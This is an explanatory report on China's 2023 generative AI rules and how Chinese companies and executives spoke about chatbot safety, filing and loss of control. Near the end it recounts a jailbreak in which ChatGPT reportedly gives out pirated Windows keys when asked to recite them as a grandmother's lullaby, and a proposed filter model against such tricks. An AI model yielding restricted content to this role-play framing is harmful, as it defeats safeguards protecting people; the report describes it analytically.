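# How Chinese AI companies spoke about safety after the 2023 generative AI rules

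## What the 2023 rules required of chatbot companies

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Measures) are China's rules for chatbots, image generators and similar services open to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies published them on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Over the following weeks, Baidu, SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies opened their chatbots to the public. They talked about safety at launch and afterwards in speeches, ethics reports, user agreements and pledges. Comparing these statements with the law's requirements shows whether any of them went further.

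Chinese companies introduced their chatbots before the rules took effect. Baidu showed Ernie Bot, its answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT, in March 2023, and competitors brought out theirs over the spring. At first only limited groups of testers could use them, which kept the services small but did not clearly exempt them from the law. A week after the Measures took effect, 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, warned in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a test version is not automatically exempt, and that a test with enough users may count as a service to the public. They also reported that on 31 July a leading app store operator had announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, saying they lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

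### The duties, article by article

The CAC released a draft on 11 April, took comments until 10 May and adopted the text on 23 May. The official Chinese version, 国家网信办 (CAC)'s *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), is dated 10 July. In English translation, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has 24 short articles. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", meaning any organisation or individual that offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface that lets other companies build on its model (Art. 22). Research and internal use are exempt as long as nobody offers the result to the mainland public (Art. 2).

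Article 4 sets out the general principles. The first requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also bars them from generating content that other laws already prohibit. The main kinds it lists are incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security or to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and fake and harmful information. Keeping a model within these limits is called content security.

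The same article requires providers to take effective measures, from designing the algorithm to running the service, to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health. The English translation also lists race, which was in the April draft but is not in the final Chinese text, as shown in the law firm 汉坤's comparison of the two Chinese versions, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). Providers must also respect intellectual property and other people's privacy, reputation and health, and take effective measures to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable.

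Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and to work to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. When people label data by hand, Article 8 requires providers to give them clear instructions, train them and spot-check their work.

Under Article 9, the company that offers the service is responsible for generated content as if it had produced that content itself. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, explain that Chinese law had previously separated content producers from platforms. Whoever made a piece of content was directly liable for it, while a platform that merely carried it was liable only if it knew, or should have known, that the content broke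 the law. A chatbot company now has both sets of responsibilities. Some Chinese legal scholars think this is too heavy a burden for a young industry, since users steer the output with their questions. Zou and Zhang reply that the provider helps shape each answer by training and tuning the model, though they too would like a "safe harbour", an exemption for providers that meet set conditions.

*Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (Pi, 2024) also objects that the word "provider" covers both the company that builds a model and the company that rents it. Under Article 4, a small firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model must prevent discrimination in the choice of training data it has never seen. Baidu and Alibaba largely avoid this problem because they train their own models. They also cannot blame a supplier, which gives them a reason to describe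 their control over content confidently.

When illegal content appears, Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities. If a user breaks the law, the provider must warn the user, limit functions or cut off the service, keep the records, and report that to the authorities too.

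Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing (备案, *bei'an*, a registration with the regulator) from any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older internet rules. 解 and 赵 advised clients to read it broadly, as covering almost any service open to an indefinite group of users. Under Article 19, inspectors may ask a provider to explain the sources of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work.

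The remaining duties are closer to consumer protection. Companies must state whom the service is for and keep minors from becoming addicted to it (Art. 10), collect no unnecessary personal information (Art. 11), label generated images and video (Art. 12), keep the service stable (Art. 13) and run a complaints channel (Art. 15). Article 21 applies the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information to breaches. If those laws don't cover a breach, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Breaches can also lead to police sanctions or criminal prosecution.

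Zou and Zhang find little new in the design of the rules, apart from provider responsibility and the specific demands on training data. Much of the rest restates earlier rules on algorithms, deepfakes and online content. Companies such as Baidu and Alibaba had been talking about duties of this kind for years before they launched chatbots.

### From the April draft to the final text

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the full April draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The draft was stricter than the final rules on most points, but not all.

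| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if not offered to the public (Art. 2) |
| Truth of output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Effective measures to raise accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure its truth and accuracy (Art. 7) | Effective measures to improve both (Art. 7) |
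| Prohibited output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop it, delete it, correct the model, report it; no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Security assessment | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Services able to sway opinion or mobilise people; no timing given (Art. 17) |
| Overreliance and addiction | All users (Art. 10) | Minors (Art. 10) |
| Fines under the Measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |
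| Political content | Subversion, separatism, harm to national unity and others (Art. 4) | Adds harm to national security and interests, the nation's image and social stability (Art. 4) |

For both the truth of a chatbot's output and its training data, the draft required companies to achieve a result, while the final rules require them to make an effort. No developer can guarantee that a language model will always write what is true, so every chatbot would have violated the draft from launch. Under the final text, a company can comply by showing that it took effective measures. Pi says the data rules changed from requirements into guidelines, which slightly overstates the change, because providers still "shall" comply with Article 7, although it now demands less of them.

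The final rules listed more kinds of banned political content than the draft and added a duty to report illegal content to the authorities. They tightened political control while easing engineering requirements and costs, so the common description of them as softened is only partly right.

The Measures also promote the industry. Article 3 gives equal weight to "development and security". Article 5 encourages the use of generative AI in every field and the creation of "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content, and Article 6 supports home-grown algorithms and chips, shared computing power and public training data. The economic planning agency and the science ministry signed the text, which they had not done for the two earlier AI regulations. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the CAC's explanation to the press, lists false information, violations of personal information rights, data security and bias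 as the problems that made rules necessary. Its list of steps to help the industry is much longer. A company that spoke of innovation and responsible management together was therefore following the structure of the law.

### What the rules leave out

The Measures contain nothing about loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, pointed this out in 2023 but noted that the filing system and security assessments could one day help manage such risks. The Measures also don't mention AI-assisted weapons or any other catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. The draft listed writing malicious software among the misuses for which a user should lose access (Art. 19), but the final text refers only to "illegal activities". Because the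 rules apply only to services offered to the public, they don't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, however powerful it is.

Chinese officials were already calling for human control of AI before the Measures came out, so ignorance does not explain the gap. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces this demand to ethical norms from an expert committee of the science ministry in September 2021. In July 2023, the month the Measures came out, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", as Concordia AI reported. On 15 August, the day the Measures took effect, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law, without legal force, that would require providers of the riskiest systems to ensure that a human can step in at any point.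 Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand for human control in October 2023.

A Chinese executive who spoke in 2023 about losing control of AI was going beyond the Measures, but not necessarily beyond what officials were saying in other settings.

The Measures are still in force, alongside newer rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an April 2026 overview by lawyers at Han Kun, lists later rules on labelling, ethics review and chatbots that act as companions. Of these, the closest to addressing loss of control in its summary is a 2026 rule that requires outside experts to conduct a further ethics review of highly autonomous decision systems in safety-sensitive settings.

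### How filing came to work as permission

Formally, filing only creates a record. Article 17 refers companies to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which requires a provider to register within ten working days after starting the service. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan places this in a long Chinese tradition of registries, including those for construction projects, books and car colours. These registries are meant to inform the government rather than to license activity, though Sheehan adds that the distinction has become less clear for algorithms.

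*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* gives the fullest account of how practice differs from the written rules. Its author, Bit Wise, is a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk who spoke in spring 2024 with several Chinese lawyers experienced in the process. A company first files its algorithm online, which is largely a formality. If the product is a public chatbot, the authorities then start a second, much harder procedure, which lawyers call the large model filing. The company submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its data labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial office of the CAC accounts for testing the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. No company formally fails, but the testing and adjustment can continue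 for a long time. No official document lists the testers' criteria, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security comes first.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this procedure registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observation that many firms now only register their assessments with a local CAC office. It also quotes Sheehan, who holds that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's reading fits the evidence better for large public chatbots, since officials test them before launch and can delay the launch. But the lawyers contradicted one another on details and described the procedure as constantly changing.

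The record is thinner for the summer of 2023, the period that matters most for the first launches. According to Bit Wise, some lawyers then spoke of a "security assessment 2.0", because the state had fallen back on a 2018 procedure for new technologies. Writing in August 2023, 解 and 赵 found the assessments already demanding, with questions about staffing, internal rules, data security and content review. They reported that an algorithm filing usually took two to three months, although the legal limit was thirty working days. They also warned that the police and the industry ministry ran their own assessments.

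The CAC counted 190 filed models in August 2024, and by the end of February 2026 the total stood at 796 services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Live products must now show users their model name and their filing or registration number. In 2023, a full public launch was a sign to the market that the regulator had allowed the product, so a company could rely on that approval in its launch announcement without describing any safeguards.

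### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Sheehan notes that it can refer to the extreme risks that concern safety researchers abroad, to the protection of a model against hackers, or to content security on sensitive political topics. English translations hide this ambiguity because the translator has to choose one word. Article 13 requires a company to provide an *anquan* service, which one English version translates as "safe, stable, and sustained" and Zou and Zhang translate as "secure, stable, and continuous". *Anquan* is also the word for the "security" that Article 3 balances against development and for the "security" in "security assessment".

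Analysts disagree about how much to read into the word. Sheehan argues that its official meaning has been widening. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* in a passage that also covered food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosafety, while chatbot content came up in a different section. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution because violations of the core socialist values come first in the list of 31 risks in the technical standard that the CAC released in 2025. Both observations can hold, since party strategists and the officials who handle chatbot filings can use the same word for different concerns. In a company statement from 2023, the meaning has to be judged from context. *Anquan* beside "content", "data" or "compliance" refers to duties in the Measures, and it has a broader meaning only if the statement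 explicitly mentions something like human control or dangerous capabilities. An English press release that promises "AI safety" may be a translation of a sentence about content security.

### Four levels of safety statement

Company statements differ in how close they are to the Measures, and a four-level scale makes these differences easier to see. The scale is this report's own interpretation, not a published coding scheme, and the example sentences are invented.

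1. The company reports approval. "Our chatbot has completed its filing and is now open to everyone."
2. The company repeats a duty. "Our model upholds the core socialist values, and we protect our users' personal information."
3. The company adds a safeguard or a detail that the Measures do not require. "Before launch we paid an outside team to look for dangerous medical advice, and we are publishing what it found."
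4. The company names a risk that the Measures do not address. "A future model may resist our attempts to correct it, and we do not yet know how to prevent this."

A company that reports regulatory approval or repeats its legal duties is using compliance-framed language, which presents safety as meeting the law or having the regulator's consent. These statements can be true, and a company that speaks about safety only in this way may still do more in private.

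The numbers measure distance from the text of the Measures, not merit. A published test of present-day harms may protect more people than a remark about machines escaping human control that commits the speaker to nothing. The line between repeating a duty and adding a safeguard is also less clear than it looks, because companies must also meet filing requirements that are not in the Measures. By 2024, at least, a company had to submit its list of blocked keywords to the regulator, so a company that describes its list is describing something the filing required, even if it seems to be volunteering a detail.

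## Launch announcements, August to September 2023

News of the first approvals broke late on 30 August 2023, two weeks after the Measures took effect. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023), a translated report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, says the news about Baidu came out at around 11 p.m. Baidu posted it on its social media accounts and opened Ernie Bot at once, ending the waiting list. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) cited people familiar with the matter as its source for the approvals, and the regulator, the CAC, did not answer its request for comment. Much of what the public learned about the approvals therefore came from the approved companies.

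### Who opened when

Baidu, SenseTime (an AI company best known for image recognition) and two startups, Zhipu AI and Baichuan, opened chatbots to the public on 31 August, according to an early Reuters story that Dawn carried. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also had approval, but had been testing its chatbot Doubao with outside users since 17 August.

iFlytek, a speech technology company, and 360, which makes security software, followed on 5 September, as Qian (2023), in *China’s IFlytek, 360 Release AI-Powered LLMs to Public*, reported. The office software company Kingsoft opened its writing assistant the same day, according to Shine's *China-developed ChatGPT-like services accessible for the public*. Shine dates the approvals themselves to 15 August, but other outlets put them at the end of the month. It may have confused them with the Measures, which took effect on the 15th.

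Alibaba opened its model, Tongyi Qianwen, to the public on 13 September. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, launched its model, Hunyuan, on 7 September for business customers only, while the public version stayed on hold (Cao, 2023, *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises*). Bloomberg noted that products for businesses faced less government scrutiny. On 15 September Tencent said that it would open Hunyuan to the public after receiving approval (Reuters, 2023, *Tencent to launch AI model to public after regulatory approval*). Dao Insights' *Alibaba joins big tech firms in releasing AI chatbot to public* lists Tencent among the companies that had released a chatbot before Alibaba, probably because of the business launch.

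### Eight approvals or eleven

News reports differ on how many companies the regulator approved in August. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services for Public Rollout* lists eight: Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu, Baichuan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, and SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Shanghai. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* and DIGITIMES's *China greenlights first batch of 11 LLMs* both count eleven, and the DIGITIMES report includes Tencent and Huawei.

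The counts of eight and eleven can both be right. Tencent and Huawei are based in Guangdong province, and iFlytek, based in Anhui province, said on 31 August that it was also in the first batch. Adding these three to the eight from Beijing and Shanghai makes eleven. The lower count probably leaves out the rest of the country, although this is an inference from partial lists.

Alibaba also claimed a place in the first batch when it launched in September, which makes it harder to count the companies in that batch. On 31 August Yicai had reported that Alibaba had applied for a permit and might join the group soon, and Pandaily had named Alibaba, iFlytek and 360 as missing from the list. Companies seem to have used "first batch" loosely, to include approvals that came within a few weeks of Baidu's.

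Sources counted between three and eight launches on 31 August. The broker Zheshang Securities counted three in a note carried by Yicai. Yicai's news story and the early Reuters story both counted four, and Reuters (2023) raised its count to five later that day. The fifth could be ByteDance or MiniMax, since Bloomberg reported that ByteDance had made its chatbot available and that MiniMax had confirmed its approval. China Daily (2023) wrote that all eight had opened, and TMTPost's *iFlytek Releases Large AI Model to Public following Baidu and Douyin* counted eleven approvals and eight launches.

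Four or five launches is a better figure than eight, which is almost certainly too high. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had approval for its model but had not introduced it yet, and Yicai found only four services open for registration. China Daily and TMTPost probably counted every approved model in the two cities as launched.

The companies that could open their services in August were a small minority of the industry. Yicai reported almost 80 Chinese models with more than one billion parameters, most of them available only to small groups of testers. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that the CAC had registered 64 services by December. The companies that opened in August had a lead worth advertising, which helps to explain what their announcements contained.

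### What each company announced

Baidu's English statement, quoted in DW's *China* (2023), is about access and abilities. Baidu said it was "thrilled" to open Ernie Bot to the general public and promised new apps that would show off the "four core abilities" of generative AI: understanding, generation, reasoning and memory. Robin Li, the chief executive, said the launch would bring in "massive" feedback, which would help Baidu improve the product quickly. The Chinese announcement had much the same content. Visit Beijing's *The first batch of large AI models open to the public* (2023) and Pandaily both report the four abilities and Baidu's claim to be the first to open fully to the public. According to TechNode, Li expected feedback from hundreds of millions of internet users.

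No outlet quotes Baidu on safety. When these reports mention regulatory approval, the reporters add it as background. Baidu may have thought the approval too obvious to mention, since no company could fully open its service to the public without the regulator's consent.

In the passage on feedback, Li presented users' conversations with the chatbot as material for a better model. He did not mention the Measures, although such conversations can contain personal information, which Articles 7 and 11 protect. Using them this way is compatible with both articles if Baidu asked for consent and filtered what it kept, but readers could not tell from the launch coverage whether it did.

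A day later Baidu published its first usage figures. Ernie Bot had answered more than 33.42 million questions on 31 August and had passed one million daily users within 19 hours, according to Pandaily's *Baidu ERNIE Bot Answers 33.42 Million Questions on the 1st Opening Day*. Baidu was legally responsible for those answers under Article 9. The figures Pandaily reported do not include how many answers were false or how many questions the chatbot refused.

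SenseTime did mention approval, saying that SenseChat was opening after the authorities had approved it (Ma, 2023, *SenseTime's large language model service open for registration*). The rest of the article is about computing power and test scores. SenseTime and its research partners used about 10,000 graphics processors to develop the underlying model, InternLM, and SenseTime said the latest version had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on 12 tests. A spokesperson told Reuters that SenseChat was "fully available to serve all users".

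Baichuan and Zhipu, the two startups that opened on the same day, took different approaches. Baichuan announced that it had registered under the Interim Measures, giving their full name, and invited users to try the model's question answering and writing. TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI launches generative AI assistant Zhipu Qingyan* (2023) summarises Zhipu's statement, covering the model behind its new assistant, where to download it and what it can do, from creative writing to code. The summary doesn't mention approval or safety. Yet Zhipu confirmed its approval when Bloomberg asked, as did Baichuan and MiniMax, so it was evidently willing to talk about it. Either Zhipu left the approval out of its statement or TechNode left it out of the summary.

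iFlytek spoke twice. On 31 August, while its competitors were opening, it said that it was among the first companies to finish filing under the 24 articles of the Measures, as Ma (2023), in *iFlytek files in accordance with AI measures*, reported. It also said that it expected the authorities to notify the approved companies within a week or so. So iFlytek had finished its filing and still could not open. The gap fits the procedure that lawyers later described to ChinaTalk.

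Baidu had faced the same gap between filing and launch earlier that summer. KrASIA reports that Ernie Bot was on a CAC list of 41 registered algorithms, published on 20 June under the older rules on deepfakes. Baidu could truthfully have said in June that it had filed an algorithm with the regulator, but it still had to wait ten weeks to open Ernie Bot to the public. "Completed filing" can therefore refer to procedures of very different weight, and a reader has to check which rules the company names.

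When iFlytek opened its AI model service to the public on 5 September, it said that the relevant authorities had approved the service, then described its business. *iFlytek's AI large language model service open to public* (Ma, 2023) reports that the company had worked with over 10,000 enterprises and that developers had built more than 12,000 assistant applications on its model. Qian quotes its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, promising a "personal AI assistant for every person" that would meet society's urgent needs. This promise of access resembles Article 5 of the Measures, which encourages the use of generative AI in every field, more than any of the articles that restrain providers.

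Qian reports 360's launch on the same day without quoting the company. Tencent's English press release of 7 September announced a product for businesses to build on. Tencent said the model had over 100 billion parameters and was trained on more than two trillion tokens (fragments of text), and that the company had data centres in 26 geographic areas. A week later, Tencent said the launch of the public version depended on approval.

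### Alibaba's announcement, phrase by phrase

Alibaba's launch is the best one to examine in detail because at least seven outlets covered it and each reported different parts of the announcement. The company's cloud division announced the launch on WeChat on 13 September. Together, the reports contain seven separate claims.

The first is that Tongyi Qianwen had completed its filing. Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud’s Qwen-VL Officially Opens to the Whole Society Today* describes it as approved for filing "in its initial batch", and AASTOCKS's *Alibaba Cloud's open-source AI model "Tongyi Qianwen" is officially open* (2023) describes it as "initially approved for record filing". Both are probably attempts to translate the Chinese for "among the first to pass". This phrase matches Article 17 and reports approval, so it belongs at level 1.

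Next, Alibaba said that the model was open to the public, that anyone could use it on the company's website and that businesses could connect to it through a programming interface. The sentence, as reported, tells customers how to get the product but does not mention that offering the interface also brings a provider's legal duties.

The third claim is that more than 200,000 enterprises and organisations had applied to test the model within a month of its first trial in April. The fourth is that partners including the phone maker Oppo, Zhejiang University and two of Alibaba's own businesses, the shopping site Taobao and the office app DingTalk, would train their own models or build applications on Alibaba's. No outlet reports a statement about safety in this part of the announcement. One would clearly have been useful, because the Measures leave open how two companies should divide their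 duties when one builds on the other's model.

The fifth claim, quoted by TechNode, is that a question-and-answer feature Taobao was testing would give shoppers "more precise recommendations". Precision here means matching shoppers with suitable products, so the phrase does not get a level, even though it resembles the call in Article 4 for providers to make their output more accurate.

In the sixth, Alibaba said it wanted to "let every ordinary person and enterprise benefit from LLMs" (large language models). China Economic Review's *Alibaba opens AI model to public* takes the quote from the South China Morning Post. Like Liu's promise of an assistant for everyone, the statement is about making the technology widely available.

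The last claim, that Alibaba would soon release an open-source version of the model, is the most interesting for safety, although the reports present it only as good news. BusinessWorld's *Alibaba opens AI model Tongyi Qianwen to the public* reported the plan from Reuters, and Dao Insights quotes its aim to "lower the threshold of using large models". Alibaba can correct a model on its own servers, as Article 14 requires when illegal content appears, but it cannot recall or correct copies that other people have downloaded. The reported passages don't describe a precaution for this, which would have reached level 3, or name a danger outside the Measures, such as someone retraining the model to attack computer systems, which would have reached level 4.

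Of the seven claims, one concerns safety, and it reports approval.

### The safety phrases and their levels

The phrases from the other launches look much the same. The table lists every safety-related phrase that the news reports attribute to a company, including what Zhipu and MiniMax told Bloomberg outside their launch texts.

| Company and date | Phrase, in substance | Article | Level | Reported by |
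|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 31 August | None reported | – | – | DW, TechNode |
| SenseTime, 31 August | Opened after the authorities approved it | 17 | 1 | Ma |
| Baichuan, 31 August | Registered under the Interim Measures | 17 | 1 | Pandaily |
| Zhipu and MiniMax, 30–31 August | Confirmed approval to a reporter | 17 | 1 | Bloomberg |
| iFlytek, 31 August | Among the first to finish filing under the Measures | 17 | 1 | Ma |
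| iFlytek, 5 September | Opened after the relevant authorities approved it | 17 | 1 | Ma |
| 360, 5 September | No wording reported | – | – | Qian |
| Alibaba, 13 September | Approved for filing in the first batch | 17 | 1 | Pandaily, AASTOCKS |
| Tencent, 15 September | Public launch to follow regulatory approval | 17 | 1 | Reuters |

Every phrase matches Article 17 and stays at level 1. Nobody raised loss of control, which is unsurprising in a product launch. It is more surprising that nobody reached level 2. No company is on record as promising, at launch, to uphold the core socialist values, protect personal information or prevent discrimination. Coverage in DW and TMTPost, for instance, mentions socialist values, but only where the journalists are summarising the law. The companies themselves mostly talked about downloads, partners and processors, though someone who read only the headlines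 and background paragraphs could easily think they had recited the official values.

"Approved" is also a stronger word than those used in Article 17. Baichuan stayed close to the article's wording by saying it had registered, while SenseTime and iFlytek said the authorities had approved them. Translation may account for some of the difference. Still, companies that had just been through the procedure publicly described it as permission, which supports Sheehan's view of how filing worked in practice.

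SenseTime's shares rose by as much as 7.3% in Hong Kong on news of the approval and Baidu's by as much as 4.8%, and an analyst at the bank Jefferies called it "a positive surprise to the Street". Investors' interest in approval may also explain why iFlytek, a listed company that could not yet open its chatbot to the public, told the press on 31 August that its filing was complete. By claiming approval, a company told users that its product was legal and investors that it could start competing for customers. It also implied that its chatbot had passed the official assessment, without saying which risks the assessors had examined.

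The table's reliability depends on what reporters cut from the announcements, and coverage of Alibaba's launch gives some indication of how much they cut. Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) reports that, according to the company, the launch followed the approval of its registration. Reuters and TechNode, writing about the WeChat post, presented the approval as their own inference from the launch. Either Alibaba issued two texts, or both outlets left out the sentence about registration, the most newsworthy one in the post. Pandaily kept the sentence but gave the wrong name for the model. Outlets that report a short announcement this loosely could also have left out a line about content review or data protection, so level 2 of the table may be empty partly because of editing.

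Press coverage is better evidence for Level 4. Foreign reporters were looking for the political angle, and DW gave several paragraphs of a short article to censorship. If Baidu or Alibaba had warned at launch that advanced AI might escape human control, at least one outlet would probably have reported it. The coverage is therefore decent evidence that no company said anything that startling, though it remains poor evidence that companies didn't mention their routine duties.

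A company that left safety out of its announcement was not necessarily indifferent to it either. The companies must have prepared pages of safety material, whatever its quality, to pass the security assessments that 解 and colleagues described that August, but they chose not to use it in texts meant to attract users.

The report of 360's public launch leaves out much of what the company has said about safety. *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布*, an undated article on the news site Huanqiu, promotes 360's models for business customers and lists four principles for them: safe, good, trustworthy and controllable (安全、向善、可信、可控). It also names network security, data security and algorithm security as the three main problems of large models, and says that 360 has made the security of AI models a research goal. Because 360 sells security software, these statements also serve as advertising.

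"Controllable" in that list seems to refer to ordinary security, since the article is about products for particular industries and all three of its problems concern security in that sense. Dao Insights says the official assessment that every public chatbot had to pass was meant to make services "reliable and controllable", so a company that called its model controllable in 2023 was using the same word as the approval process. The word might suggest level 4, because the Measures have no provision on keeping AI under human control, but without further detail it does not show that the company was worried about a system that people could no longer stop.

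## Speeches and interviews by company leaders

Baidu's Robin Li gave the plainest known warning about advanced AI from the head of a large Chinese technology company in 2023. He spoke on 26 May at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing to which Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter. This was three months before the first launches, when the public had seen only the April draft of the Measures.

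### Robin Li's warning

Li called the speech "Large Models are Changing the World", and most of it was about benefits. Baidu Tech Salon's *How Large Models Are Redefining AI and Shaping the Next Industrial Revolution*, a condensed English version of a post from Baidu's technology department, has six parts, and only the last touches on risk. Li predicted that within ten years half of all jobs would involve prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for an AI model, and that this skill would affect pay more than coding skill would. Li also predicted that billions of people would each have a knowledgeable assistant at any hour. Baidu was rebuilding all its products around AI, and Li credited its progress partly to working on every layer of the technology, from chips to applications.

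According to Concordia AI, Li worried about developments harmful to humanity and said that people must avoid losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no chief executive of a major Chinese technology company who had publicly mentioned loss of control before. The remark reaches level 4, but it is hard to tell how strongly Li put it, because Concordia AI paraphrases it and the condensed version has only a phrase about "control and societal impact".

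Li called for countries with advanced AI to respond to the danger by cooperating on international rules, inspired by the idea of a "community of common destiny for humankind", a slogan of Xi's foreign policy. Li added that a country must first join the card table to "obtain discourse power and gain an entrance ticket to the global competition". This implies that China needs strong models of its own, so Li's warning was also an argument for building more AI. Neither account mentions any step Baidu itself would take, such as testing its models for dangerous behaviour.

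Concordia AI thought the speech could signal that Baidu was open to discussing safety cooperation with foreign developers. That is possible, but the proposal was addressed to countries, used the government's diplomatic language, and did not commit Baidu to anything.

Li was still early. Chinese officials and their advisers had already called for human control of AI, but Xi's first known public mention of loss of control specific to AI came three years later, at the 2026 World AI Conference, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. DigiChina's contributor doubts that even Xi's remark shows concern about the risks that foreign safety researchers mean by the term. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) expects proposals framed around loss of control to win little support, and sees more hope for cooperation against people who misuse AI.

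### Li before and after

Eight days before the warning, Li had told the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin nearly the opposite. In *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*, Ma (2023) reports Li as saying that the greatest danger for humanity was stagnation and a lack of invention rather than the uncertainty that innovation brings. Li also said that large models would create jobs rather than reduce them.

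On 26 June, a month after the warning, Li spoke at the Nishan Dialogue in Qufu, a World Internet Conference event. He mentioned the card table again, but in Global Times' *China's AI model has certain foundation* (2023), a place at it would bring China a stronger digital industry, and the article does not mention loss of control. Li said that the governance challenges of AI models "cannot be ignored" and asked for a balance between regulation and development. *Building secure, trusted AI* (Ma, 2023) adds a call for laws, institutions and ethical standards, with room to experiment and correct mistakes. All of this is close to Article 3 of the Measures, which the CAC published less than three weeks later.

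TMTPost's Li Dan (2023) reports that Robin Li also promoted Ernie 3.5 in Qufu, presenting it as both a security and a technical upgrade, with improvements in "content safety". In the same speech, he claimed that the model trained twice as fast as version 3.0 and answered 17 times faster.

By the autumn Li was speaking about other subjects. At the launch of Ernie 4.0 on 17 October, he talked about the model's abilities and compared it with OpenAI's (Fortune, 2023). On 15 November he told an industry forum in Shenzhen that companies were squandering resources on large language models, according to Table.Media's *Baidu CEO warns against resource waste in AI race* (2023). Confino (2023), in *Building AI models is an ‘enormous waste of social resources’*, noted that Baidu had released its latest model only a month before. The complaint suited Baidu, which already had an approved model and wanted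 others to build applications on it. It also fits Li's earlier statement in Qufu that the number of AI applications matters more than the number of models. In later remarks reported by Yicai Global, Li described AI "as good as humans" as a solution to countries' population problems.

### Zhou Hongyi's narrower and more practical worries

Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, talked about AI risk more often than Li and in more practical terms, though not at first. At the Tianjin congress on 18 May, Zhou predicted a new industrial revolution and an era of "super AI" with profound social impact, according to China Daily's *360 Security Group founder* (2023). In Qufu on 26 June, he named data leaks and untrustworthy content among the weaknesses of public models, and proposed specialised models for governments and businesses as the remedy. He called for models that are secure, trustworthy and controllable,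 and said that in a company, for example, they should serve as assistants to the business and its employees.

Zhou made his most detailed remarks on 9 August at ISC 2023, an internet security conference, six days before the Measures took effect. Ma (2023), in *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕*, reports two examples, both about ChatGPT. Zhou said ChatGPT will not give out pirated Windows serial numbers on request, but will if the user claims that a grandmother used to recite them as a lullaby and asks it to describe the scene. He also said that a chatbot with no answer confidently makes one up, which may help a novelist but could be disastrous if it wrongly finds cancer in a medical scan.

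Zhou then described a safeguard that 360 had recently proposed, in which a small AI model between the user and the chatbot would sort requests and check answers. It would not need to be very capable or know anything about crime, so a trick that got bomb-making instructions out of the large model would presumably get nothing from the small one. Zhou said this would solve the content security problem to some degree. The Measures do not require a second model as a filter, so the proposal reaches level 3.

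An official of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau told the same conference that generative AI had unsolved problems with accuracy, truthfulness and values. Zhou's examples concerned accuracy and truthfulness, along with crime. In an introductory note, the newspaper's editor went much further and warned that generative AI out of control could bring devastating disaster to human society, but Ma doesn't quote any such warning from Zhou.

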